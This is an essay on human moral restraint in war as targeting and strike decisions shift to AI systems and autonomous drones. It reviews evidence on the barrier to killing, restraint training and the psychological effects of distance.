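# Keeping human moral restraint in war when machines share in the killing

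## Where people and machines each act in a decision to kill

Moral restraint in war is whatever leads a person to hold back from killing on moral grounds. It can be a feeling, a norm that soldiers learn in training, or a rule they have accepted as their own. The feeling, called the barrier to killing, is a reluctance to kill another human being that most people seem to have to some degree. Armies train soldiers to overcome this reluctance in battle, and also give them norms and rules that limit whom they may kill.

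Moral restraints on killing in war work on people, but armed forces have handed more and more of the work of an attack to machines, which find targets, recommend strikes and, in some weapons, carry them out. As a result, people who could hold back now take fewer of the steps that lead to a death. Whether restraint survives, and which institutions could preserve it, depends on where people still take part in an attack and what they can do there.

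### One strike, step by step

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. Suppose a brigade wants to cut the enemy's supplies, and a truck has stopped beside a farmhouse thirty kilometres behind the enemy's front line.

The first step is detection. Surveillance drones, satellites, radars and radio intercepts produce far more material than any staff can look through, so machines now do much of the sifting. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic 2026) describes Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American arms company Anduril. Lattice combines data from drones, cameras, radars and surveillance towers into a single picture, filters out noise and sends the operator what it rates as important. When the data are poor, it can recommend sending a drone for another look.

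Somebody then has to identify the object, and image recognition does part of this. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone whose neural network learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. Such a network gives only the class of an object. People mostly still determine whether a particular truck carries shells or a family's furniture, from the road it took, the men who loaded it or a remark in an intercepted call.

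An analyst who thinks the truck is worth attacking nominates it as a candidate, giving a location, a reason and a priority. Software increasingly shares this step by ranking candidates and proposing what to do about them. Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that the ministry wants a single system that would recommend battlefield decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command (*Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, AsiaOne, 2026).

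Newer designs would have software do more of the work up to this point. A language-model agent combines the kind of model behind chatbots with tools such as databases and sensors. It repeatedly plans, acts and checks the result until it reaches a goal. In Davidovic's example, a commander says in plain language that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. The agent searches every feed, finds that three cameras caught a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer with its reasoning. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice contains such an agent. But the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 includes plans for agents in work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

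Before anyone approves the attack, the staff estimate the harm to civilians. They ask who lives in the farmhouse, whether those people are at home, how far the blast will carry, and whether a smaller weapon or a later attack would do. Computers can calculate the blast, but the number of people indoors is a guess based on whatever the sensors picked up. There is no formula for deciding whether destroying one truck justifies harming that many people, so a commander makes that judgment, often with a legal adviser.

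The same commander, or another with the authority, then approves or rejects the strike. In current American practice, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), AI may help detect, identify and prioritise targets, while a human keeps authority over the final decision to engage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force, which leaves some room for interpretation. Ukraine also works on the principle that a person stays in the loop on combat decisions.

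The next step after approval is releasing the weapon. Russian and Ukrainian troops launch thousands of drones a day at each other. AsiaOne reports that pilots still fly most of them, though software often takes over near the target. The last step is assessment. Another drone films the wreck, and an analyst judges whether the truck is out of action, whether the strike hurt anyone else and whether to hit the truck again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, but its findings about the people in the farmhouse depend on what the camera could see.

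A two-person drone crew may complete all seven steps in minutes, while an air campaign can spread them over days and dozens of people, most of whom never see the truck.

### Recommending an attack and making one

Most of the software in that sequence is decision-support software, which finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Examples are Lattice, in its targeting role, and Maven, the US military's best-known targeting system. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's widely cited definition, which also depends on whether the weapon can both select and attack targets "without human intervention".

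Decision support and autonomous weapons differ in what happens between the recommendation and the attack, though they may use identical software. A recognition network that draws a red square around a truck on a pilot's screen is decision support. If the same output controls the steering and the warhead, with no pilot in between, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Small Wars Journal points out that armies built their rules and purchasing around hardware that stays the same for years, whereas a software update can expand what a weapon does within a week. A drone that passed its legal review as an aid to pilots could therefore become an autonomous weapon through a software update alone.

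Some scholars object to the idea that an autonomous weapon decides anything. Renic and Schwarz cite the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that such weapons only carry out targeting rules that humans programmed into them. They reply that this is true but incomplete, because engineers train these systems rather than merely program them, and nobody can count on a trained system to work as intended in the confusion of a war zone. Both sides accept that a person chose to switch the weapon on, but they disagree about whether that choice is a decision about each death that follows.

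### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can only watch the weapon and stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody is involved once the weapon is active.

The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small Ukrainian attack drone that dozens of units use, has a human in the loop. Its onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, but the maker stresses that humans select the target. In a test flight that NPR describes, a pilot with the call sign Professor steered the drone by hand toward an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his monitor, and when a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car.

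That last stretch is automated because jamming near the target cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and a drone that steers itself no longer needs the link. Ukrainian units adopted such terminal guidance on a large scale for short-range drones in 2025 and for medium-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a publication on military affairs. Longer-range models also navigate without satellite signals. They compare the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images and then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, as the ministry explains in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Air defence divides the work in the same way. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes interceptors for which a person selects the incoming drone and authorises the engagement, and the machine does the rest,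 so one operator can deal with more attackers per minute.

In all these cases a person approves an attack on a particular target, but the approval comes earlier than it used to. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover its last 500 metres. In that time a passer-by could reach the targeted car, and if jamming has cut the drone's link to its operator, nobody can call it off.

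The standard example of a weapon with a human on the loop is Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the system finds, tracks and fires by itself while the crew watch and can stop it. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) counts Phalanx, together with Israel's Iron Dome, among out-of-the-loop weapons, because the crew's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. It treats the difference between the two categories as a matter of degree. Which label fits depends on whether the test is what the crew are allowed to do or what they have time to do. Both systems fire at missiles and rockets, so the barrier to killing has little effect in either case.

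The evidence is thinner for cases where machines attacked people with no human in the loop. The best known is a test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described to *New Scientist* in 2026. He said that around the middle of 2024, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Chasiv Yar in a setting called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked what they found. Pilots then flew other drones over the area, and the reported toll was "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially rules out AI control in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy, the main witness, has an interest in the matter. Small Wars Journal reports that he believes those rules should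 change and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors.

*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage, along with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI on board. These parts prove that the drone could recognise objects, but they do not by themselves prove that it picked its target without a pilot, since the Lupynis also carries a recognition network and a pilot chooses its target.

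Some weapons may pass from human to machine control during flight. The Hornet, a US-designed drone that costs about $6,000 and flies more than 100 kilometres, has been hitting Russian supply trucks for Ukraine. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the drone can select a truck or armoured vehicle by itself even without a connection to its pilot. He adds that the exact role of AI remains unclear; the manufacturer would not comment and the Ukrainian army did not reply. If Barros is right, the Hornet may have a human in the loop only while its radio link works. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, similarly describes drones and missiles that lock on automatically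 and keep guiding themselves after they lose contact with their operator.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be in use there within a few years. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard describes current systems as having "task-level autonomy", meaning automatic tracking, assisted navigation and guidance in the last stretch. There is pressure to automate more. Tsvok expects that AI systems could eventually work faster than the people who approve their proposals, so that human involvement would slow decisions down.

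### Feeling, norm and rule

Restraint covers three things that these machines affect differently. The barrier to killing is a feeling, and it requires some awareness that the target is a human being. A learned norm, such as not firing on someone who is surrendering, can hold even when a soldier feels nothing or feels rage. Rules enforced through orders, inspections and courts martial can stop a soldier who has neither the feeling nor the norm, because that soldier fears punishment. Such a rule becomes part of moral restraint only when the soldier comes to believe in it.

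Automation can weaken one of these restraints and leave another intact. An officer who approves a row of coordinates may feel no reluctance, even though every rule and court remains in place. Soldiers who have learned to look for raised hands may keep that norm, but they cannot act on it once a drone has locked on and lost its link. A pilot may feel the full moral weight of launching a weapon that then flies without a data link, but Small Wars Journal warns that such a weapon may leave no operator log or video. Without those, an investigator has little evidence for enforcing any rule.

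Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons weaken both the feelings and the norms that restrain killing. They describe dehumanisation, in which the target is treated as an item in a category; authorisation, in which approval from above relieves the individual of having to judge; and routinisation, in which killing becomes a repeated procedure. They grant that rage, fear and hatred have caused many atrocities, which is why defenders of autonomous weapons count the absence of emotion as an advantage.

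Much of what armies enforce from outside comes from international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war. Three of its duties apply to every attack:

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
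- **Precaution:** attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose means and timing that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

For the truck beside the farmhouse, distinction applies mainly when the target is identified, and proportionality applies mainly when the harm is estimated and the strike is approved. Precaution applies throughout, up to the moment of impact, including the seconds when it may be too late to recall a self-guiding drone.

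Proposals for keeping moral restraint when people and machines each act in a decision to kill fall into four kinds. The first, proximity, keeps the person who decides physically close to the target, or at least able to see it and know about it. The second requires a human decision before an attack, which diplomats often discuss as "meaningful human control". The third, accountability, makes someone answer for each strike afterwards. The fourth, refusal, lets soldiers, the companies that supply the software, or the machines themselves decline to take part. Each proposal should be judged by how it changes the behaviour of the people who use force.

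## How strong the human barrier to killing is, and how armies change it

The best-known evidence that people find it hard to kill is a statistic about American riflemen in the Second World War. S. L. A. Marshall, a newspaper reporter who became the US Army's chief historian in Europe, published it in 1947 in *Men Against Fire*. He wrote that no more than 15 per cent of the men in an average infantry company fired any weapon at the enemy during an entire engagement, and that only one in four did so in even the most aggressive companies. The others stayed in the line and shared the danger without firing.

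If Marshall was right, most armed men are too reluctant to kill to shoot even at people who are trying to kill them, and an army that hands the shooting to machines loses a powerful safeguard. If he was wrong, restraint in war must come mostly from something other than this reluctance.

### Marshall's figure and Grossman's theory

Marshall said his figure came from a group interview method he had developed himself. After a confused night battle on Makin Island in the Pacific in November 1943, he questioned the survivors together for four days, until their accounts fitted together. He took the method to Europe and reported using it with about 400 rifle companies.

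Marshall's explanations for why men did not shoot were not all compatible. He thought that a minority does most of the work in any workplace, and that fear makes some men inert. Another kind of soldier, he thought, has absorbed civilian society's horror of aggression so deeply that it "stays his trigger finger", though he hardly notices. According to American Heritage (1989), John Keegan, Max Hastings and other prominent historians repeated Marshall's figure and cited no source for it except him.

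In *On Killing* (1995), Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, argues that nearly everyone has an innate resistance to killing other people, so intense that in many circumstances soldiers will die before they overcome it. He estimates that only about 2 per cent of people lack it. He argues that Western armies learned to condition soldiers out of this resistance only after 1945, and cites Marshall's later figures, according to which 55 per cent of American infantrymen fired in Korea and more than 90 per cent in Vietnam. The book became required reading at the FBI Academy and part of the curriculum at West Point.

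Grossman also argues from biology that animals settle fights within their own species by display and submission and almost never kill. That is wrong for several species, including wolves and lions, and between 1974 and 1977 Jane Goodall documented one band of chimpanzees exterminating another. Natural selection favours individuals and their close relatives, so it would not generally lead animals to spare rivals for the good of the species. Humans could still have an inborn reluctance to kill that chimpanzees lack, but the evidence for it would have to come from humans, and most of Grossman's human evidence comes from Marshall.

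### Looking for Marshall's data

Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded an American rifle company in Germany, thought Marshall's figure was absurd. One of his old sergeants asked whether Marshall believed they had clubbed the Germans to death. Leinbaugh spent months looking for the source of the number, then contacted Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute. Spiller published his own findings in 1988.

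Spiller found that Marshall gave inconsistent totals for the companies he had interviewed: "approximately" 400 in the book, 603 in his lectures and something over 500 by 1957. Marshall also said that he needed two to four days for each company, and at that pace 400 companies would have taken him until the autumn of 1946. John Westover, the assistant who sat in on most of the European interviews, could not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired. The surviving notebooks contain no calculations that would produce a percentage. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

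Even the evidence from Makin Island, the one battle Marshall certainly studied this way, suggests the opposite. American Heritage quotes the army's published account, which two colleagues edited from Marshall's manuscript and which includes a complaint about "trigger-happy" men. When an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese soldiers in the trees, the troops began firing at bushes and kept firing after he admitted he had seen nobody.

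For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall in Korea in 1953 and watched him work. Brennan remembered Marshall spending an hour or two in a bunker with about half a dozen enlisted men, asking open questions and taking a few notes. He thought this was a very effective way to reconstruct a fight, but recalled that firing came up only incidentally. Chambers judges that Marshall's famous wartime figure for firing was "probably a guess".

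The number could still be true even without a source, so Robert Engen, a Canadian military historian, looked for wartime records that could test it. He found questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled out within weeks of leaving combat. Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), a review of Engen's book on the subject, reports that he read 161 of them and found no complaints about too little firing. The officers worried more about men who fired too much.

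Other wartime studies agree with the officers. *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) describes a British and Canadian technical staff that examined how more than 100 rifle companies used their weapons in north-west Europe between June 1944 and May 1945. Its teams interviewed private soldiers as well as officers, and they do not appear to have noticed any widespread failure to fire. The American psychologist Samuel Stouffer and his team surveyed soldiers about new men's mistakes, and the soldiers reported shooting before seeing a target far more often than freezing.

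This evidence is strong against Marshall's figure of 15 per cent, but weaker against the idea that some soldiers hold back. Engen grants that a lack of complaints about non-firing does not prove it wasn't a problem, and that some US Army reports from the war described it as one. Officers could also hear how much their men were shooting more easily than they could see where they aimed, so they might not have noticed men who deliberately shot over the enemy's head.

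Engen's other objection would hold even if Marshall's figures were accurate. Marshall seldom spent more than a few days with a company, so he could not have known whether the same men failed to fire every time or different men in each action. Soldiers also have many reasons not to fire. They may be frightened or exhausted, see nobody to shoot at, have a tacit truce with the men opposite, or be under orders not to reveal their position. Many never get the chance to fire. Leinbaugh calculated that in a standard attack by a division of 13,000 men, only about 1,500 moved forward against the enemy.

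Russell Glenn's *Reading Athena's Dance Card* (2000) relies on questionnaires that American veterans of Vietnam answered years after the war. Most said they had fired at the enemy, but some had also seen comrades fail to fire. This fits a modest version of Marshall's claim, that in many actions some soldiers do not shoot and that reluctance to kill is probably one of the reasons. Nobody has measured how much of the failure to fire it explains.

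### A bodily reaction to harmful acts

Laboratory evidence for the barrier is better controlled, though it comes from people who knew that nobody would get hurt. In the 2012 psychology paper *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues measured how much people's blood vessels tightened when they were about to perform a pretend act of violence. They used total peripheral resistance, which is calculated from mean arterial pressure and the heart's output of blood. It rises when the small blood vessels narrow, a change that accompanies unpleasant stress.

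The researchers divided 108 volunteers, aged 18 to 35, into three groups. The first group carried out five simulated attacks. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer, through a plastic pipe that covered it, and struck a rubber hand in his sleeve with a rock. They fired a metal replica handgun into his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else do all this. The third made similar movements that didn't simulate violence, such as hammering an imaginary nail and slicing a cardboard loaf. Before each action, the volunteers had a minute to think about what was coming.

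During that minute, resistance rose by an average of 75 units above its resting level in people about to perform an attack, compared with 34 in people about to watch one and 29 in people about to do something harmless. A similar gap appeared before the first action, when nobody had yet done or seen anything.

Those who performed the violence were more stressed than those who watched it. If people disliked violence only because they feel for the victim, both groups should have been about equally stressed, since the imagined injury is the same. Cushman and colleagues infer that people are also averse to the act itself, to making that movement with that object, whatever they know about the consequences.

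The result has weaknesses. Individual reactions varied so much that the groups overlapped widely, and the researchers had to drop 33 volunteers from the physiological analysis because of faulty equipment, experimenters' errors or implausible readings. On a questionnaire, those who had performed the attacks did not report a worse mood than those who had watched. Only one of the 108 volunteers declined to perform any of the actions. They had good reason to go along, since they knew the gun was fake, so the experiment measured discomfort rather than restraint.

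In a companion study, the same researchers measured people's bodily reactions while they counted backwards in sevens, and later asked them whether it would be acceptable to push one person off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest. People with stronger reactions rated the act as less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.31 among 51 people. The link disappeared when they had to answer yes or no. To show its relevance to battle, the paper cites Grossman's claim that trained soldiers often miss on purpose, so the paper is not independent support for that claim.

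Cushman and colleagues borrow an explanation of the aversion from the psychologist James Blair. A child who hits or pushes someone sees the victim cry, and after enough repetitions the movement itself becomes unpleasant. If this is right, experience shapes the gut feeling, which attaches to movements that people have learned to connect with pain. Pressing a button that releases a bomb looks and feels like pressing any other button. Cushman and colleagues suggest that such an act may not trigger the aversion at all, but they did not test this.

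### Collins on the fear of confrontation

In *Violence* (2008), the American sociologist Randall Collins argues from photographs, video recordings and eyewitness accounts that most people are bad at violence and avoid it when they can. He attributes this to what he calls confrontational tension and fear, and doubts that a moral objection to killing is the main restraint. People who face each other tend to fall into a shared rhythm of attention and emotion, and trying to attack someone disrupts that rhythm, which produces the tension and fear. Most quarrels therefore end in bluster, and most of the fighting that does occur is clumsy.

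On this account, people manage to commit violence when they find a way around the tension. They may pick a victim who is weak or has turned to run, draw confidence from a crowd of supporters, concentrate on the technique of shooting, or attack from a place where they need not face anyone. The most dangerous situation is when one side suddenly collapses after a long, tense standoff. The other side may then go into what Collins calls a forward panic and keep killing people who have stopped resisting.

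Collins also used Marshall's figures, which weakens his claims about soldiers in particular. But his theory differs from Grossman's in what it predicts about helpless victims. The moral objection to killing that Grossman describes should be strongest against killing them, because such a killing is hardest to justify. Collins's theory predicts that they are easier to kill, because confrontational tension is weakest when the victim is helpless. The many massacres of prisoners and fleeing troops fit Collins's theory better.

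The barrier may well be part conscience and part the strain of facing an opponent. But to the extent that Collins is right, some of what looks like conscience in close combat is only that strain. It would not protect people who never confront the attacker, such as a family asleep in a farmhouse beside a parked truck.

### Training soldiers to fire, and to wait

Armies trained soldiers past the barrier without settling what it consists of. After the war, the US Army replaced round bull's-eye targets with man-shaped ones. Recruits practised quick shots at targets 20 to 300 yards away instead of slow, deliberate shots at 300 yards. They repeated this until they fired almost automatically on seeing a human outline, which left little time for reluctance.

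Group pressure also helps overcome the reluctance to kill. Marshall observed that men who worked a machine gun together fired reliably, and that riflemen fired more when a leader stood near and demanded it. A soldier who fires on command can also regard the officer as responsible, and Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience suggest how far people will go in harming others when they can see the person giving the orders as responsible.

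It is hard to say how much the new training achieved, because the rise to 55 and then 90 per cent, like the original figure, rests on Marshall's word. Chambers notes that the historian Kelly Jordan accepts the Korean figure but attributes it to smaller squads and more automatic weapons, which would explain it without better training.

Training can also teach soldiers not to shoot. Engen shows that Canadian instructors in the Second World War worked hard to teach men to hold their fire, because inexperienced troops fired too early, wasted ammunition and gave away their positions. In May 1944 the army's training bulletin told men to "wait – wait and again wait even if you are frantically excited". The purpose was to kill more Germans with fewer bullets, so this was not moral restraint. But it does show that soldiers can learn to hold their fire under great stress, which gives them time to see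 whether a person in a doorway is carrying a rifle.

Spiller tells of a newly arrived American lieutenant who was with a South Vietnamese patrol when it walked into an ambush in 1971. The experienced soldiers took cover and tried to work out where the enemy was, but the lieutenant jumped up and began to empty his rifle. He explained afterwards that his instructors had taught him that only a quarter of soldiers fire in combat, so he had to set an example at once.

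### Teaching restraint

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has changed its view of how best to promote the laws of war among soldiers. In a 2004 study, *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, it stressed that soldiers obey authority and conform to their group. It therefore advised armies to write these laws into their doctrine, train soldiers in them and punish violations. It also advised instructors to teach the subject as law and politics and leave morality out, because people's moral views shift with the reasons for a war and how it is going.

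Terry and McQuinn, in *The Roots of Restraint in War*, the 2018 successor to that study, keep the advice about doctrine, training and punishment, which they find increases restraint in armies with a clear chain of command. They drop the advice to leave out morality. They judge that law influences behaviour more when instructors connect it with the values behind it and with soldiers' local norms. Restraint then lasts longer because soldiers come to hold those values themselves. Terry and McQuinn call this process socialization, and they stress that it comes from comrades as well as commanders.

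Andrew Bell studied restraint in regular armies through interviews and survey experiments, built on hypothetical situations, with 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. He examined legal, ethical and peer-based influences, according to *What Are the Roots of Restraint?*, an article by the study's researchers in Political Violence at a Glance. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that legal assessments and the opinions of unit members both influenced Australian officers more than they did enlisted soldiers, and that combining the two moved officers most towards restraint.

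This suggests that a lawyer's advice carries more weight in a unit whose members also disapprove of the strike. But these answers were about imaginary situations, and an official inquiry later found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed prisoners and civilians in Afghanistan. According to a further ICRC report, training does shift soldiers' attitudes and increases adherence to the law, but the wish to protect one's own troops and the wish to gain a military advantage work against adherence.

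### An ethics course in the middle of a war

Surveys of soldiers in the field come closer to measuring actual conduct. In 2006 the US Army first included questions about the treatment of non-combatants in its yearly mental health survey in Iraq. The results prompted a recommendation for ethics training, but a year later the army had no systematic programme and the answers had barely changed. The general commanding the multinational division in central Iraq then ordered a training programme for all his troops. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes the course and what followed in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

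A psychiatrist led the design of the training, working with a lawyer, a surgeon, a personnel officer and a chaplain. Soldiers had told earlier researchers that slide presentations did not work and that they wanted to hear from their own leaders. The team therefore chose short clips from war films, including *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, and wrote a script of points to discuss after each one. Topics included a village search after a firefight, looting, the care of wounded enemies, a child who might be a fighter, and the duty to report a comrade. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until every small group that fought together had held the discussion. A session took 60 to 90 minutes.

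The brigade held the training between December 2007 and January 2008, about halfway through a 15-month deployment. The "before" figures come from 397 of its soldiers who answered the army's 2007 survey. Three to four months after the training, the researchers drew a new random sample of 500 soldiers, of whom 421 completed an anonymous questionnaire. The table compares the brigade's answers with those from the wider surveys in Iraq.

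| Soldiers who said that they | All Iraq, 2006 (1,320) | All Iraq, 2007 (2,195) | Brigade before (397) | Brigade after (421) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces | 37% | 34% | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had damaged private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
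| would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% | 41.6% | 64.4% |

Most of these changes are too large to be due to chance. The fall in hitting and kicking could be, since so few soldiers admitted to it in either survey. The share who thought torture acceptable if it would save a soldier's life fell from 38.8 to 27.3 per cent. But after the course, more than a third of the soldiers still did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

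It is less certain that the course caused the improvement. There was no comparison brigade that went without it, and the questionnaires were anonymous, so nobody could track individual soldiers from one survey to the next. All the figures are also self-reported, and soldiers may have become more willing to give the right answers because they had just heard them from their own sergeants and officers.

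Misconduct could also have fallen simply because the brigade's last months were quieter. Warner and colleagues point out that the later sample had seen more combat, which should have made conduct worse. But the combat questions covered the whole deployment, while the later questions about conduct covered only the last three months. About half of each sample had come under attack or ambush at some point. If that share hardly rose over most of a year, the final months may have been relatively calm. Calm would not so easily explain why many more soldiers became willing to report a comrade. Warner and colleagues add that elsewhere in Iraq, soldiers who had been there longer were less willing to do so.

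Combat deserves this attention because it was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the brigade. The researchers scored each soldier's combat experiences on a scale from 0 to 45. Each extra point raised the odds of having mistreated a non-combatant or their property by about 7 per cent, so a difference of ten points roughly doubled them. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder had also behaved worse, but the link disappeared once the researchers took combat into account. Only 28 soldiers in the later sample admitted to such mistreatment, so these estimates are rough. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*, an American military paper, lists low levels of training and poor unit discipline as further warning signs.

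Abuse also occurs away from heavy combat. The Israeli military psychologist Ben Shalit found that support troops in the Israeli army broke the military code many times more often than combat troops did. His finding and the results from Iraq may both be true, since rage after losing a friend and hatred of an enemy one has never met are different causes. Both findings are hard to reconcile with a strong inborn barrier that protects civilians by itself.

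An army that wants restraint therefore has to keep maintaining it, through leaders who say what they expect, comrades who would object, and practice with cases like the ones soldiers will face. It can lose restraint without any change in human nature if it stops the training or tolerates a bad unit. The film clips used in Iraq were all about soldiers on the ground, close to the people they might harm. Someone who approves targets on a screen needs to practice with different cases, under leaders who have faced such decisions themselves. Willingness to report a comrade, which rose more than anything else in the brigade, also helps only if someone in the unit could see what happened to the people attacked.

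## Distance from the target, and proposals to keep the killer close to it

A soldier attacking a truck from a roadside ditch is close enough to see the driver's face, and the driver could shoot back. An artillery crew thirty kilometres away has only the truck's coordinates and is safe from the driver. A pilot flying a Reaper drone over the same road from a base in Nevada is much farther away and just as safe, but can watch the driver for hours.

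For most of history, soldiers who moved farther from their targets also saw less of them. *The Distance Paradox*, a Royal Air Force article on Reaper drone crews, describes how physical and psychological distance grew together in air, land and sea warfare, whereas the Reaper gives its crews a "visual intimacy" with people on the other side of the world. Proposals to keep the killer close usually restore only one of three things: physical nearness, a view of the target, or shared danger. Whether they can work depends on which of the three restrains people from killing.

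### Milgram's shocks and Rutchick's ladybugs

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The victim was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted volunteers as obedient if they went all the way to 450 volts. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers. These six bear most directly on distance:

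| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Victim in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Volunteer holds the victim's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Victim in another room, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Victim in another room, a friend or relative of the volunteer | 3 of 20 (15%) |

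Hearing the victim through a wall made almost no difference to whether volunteers continued, but having him in the room made them less likely to. Their own role also mattered, and nearly all of them carried on to the end when they only read out the questions and somebody else pressed the switch. An analyst who picks out a truck for someone else to attack is in roughly that position.

Distance from the person giving orders had the opposite effect. When the experimenter left the room and told volunteers to continue alone, 9 of 40 went to 450 volts. When he let them choose the voltage, only 1 of 40 did. Few of the volunteers wanted to hurt anyone, and most of the harm depended on someone insisting on it.

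Milgram's groups were small, and he had not designed the versions as a systematic series. Haslam and colleagues also warn that many volunteers doubted the set-up, and that recordings show the experimenter often going beyond his script. A newer experiment avoids some of these problems. Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to different room arrangements, according to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). They stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts, for ethical reasons. Nearness to the victim still reduced obedience, though most people obeyed either way. With the victim in the same room, 57 of 80 people pressed all ten switches, compared with 70 of 80 when the victim was elsewhere.

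Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting someone on orders. Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, tested whether distance changes how much people choose to kill. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the experiment. He and his colleagues gave each of 317 students ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up but killed none. Students were told to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from elsewhere and saw and heard it over a video link.

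Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer than those who worked remotely. Among the remote students, it made little difference whether they believed the machine was in the same building or on the other side of the country. The researchers conclude that the effect is "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance". *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) similarly reports that, in imagined cases, people are less willing to sacrifice someone to save others when they feel physically closer to that person.

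According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), the students who killed more insects also reported fewer negative emotions. Killing may have dulled the feeling, or the students who minded least may have killed most. Insects are a poor stand-in for people, but the remote students killed more of them than the students in the room did, even with live pictures and sound.

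### Far away, with a close view

Drone crews see their targets in close view while staying far away and out of danger. Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown both fighters and drones, interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members who had killed people in drone strikes. Some were pilots and others were sensor operators, who control the camera and the laser that guides the missile. Of those interviewed, 94 per cent had reacted psychologically to their first strike. The reactions included satisfaction as well as distress, and 22 per cent of those who felt an emotion had felt both kinds about the same event. None of the interviewees thought the work was like playing a video game.

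Twenty-two of the crew members, more than a third of those he asked about it, told him they had delayed or refused a strike because something "did not feel right". All 22 believed they had prevented the deaths of people who were not the target, though this rests on their word. About 4 per cent had avoided a strike because they did not want to kill, and half of those hid this from their superiors by manipulating the flying schedule.

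Crews with high-definition video reacted much like crews without it, and those who had tracked a man for a long time before killing him reacted much like those who had not. Danger to friendly troops did matter, as did harm, or near harm, to people or property the crew had not meant to hit. In missions involving either, crews were three to seven times as likely to report negative emotions as after a first kill.

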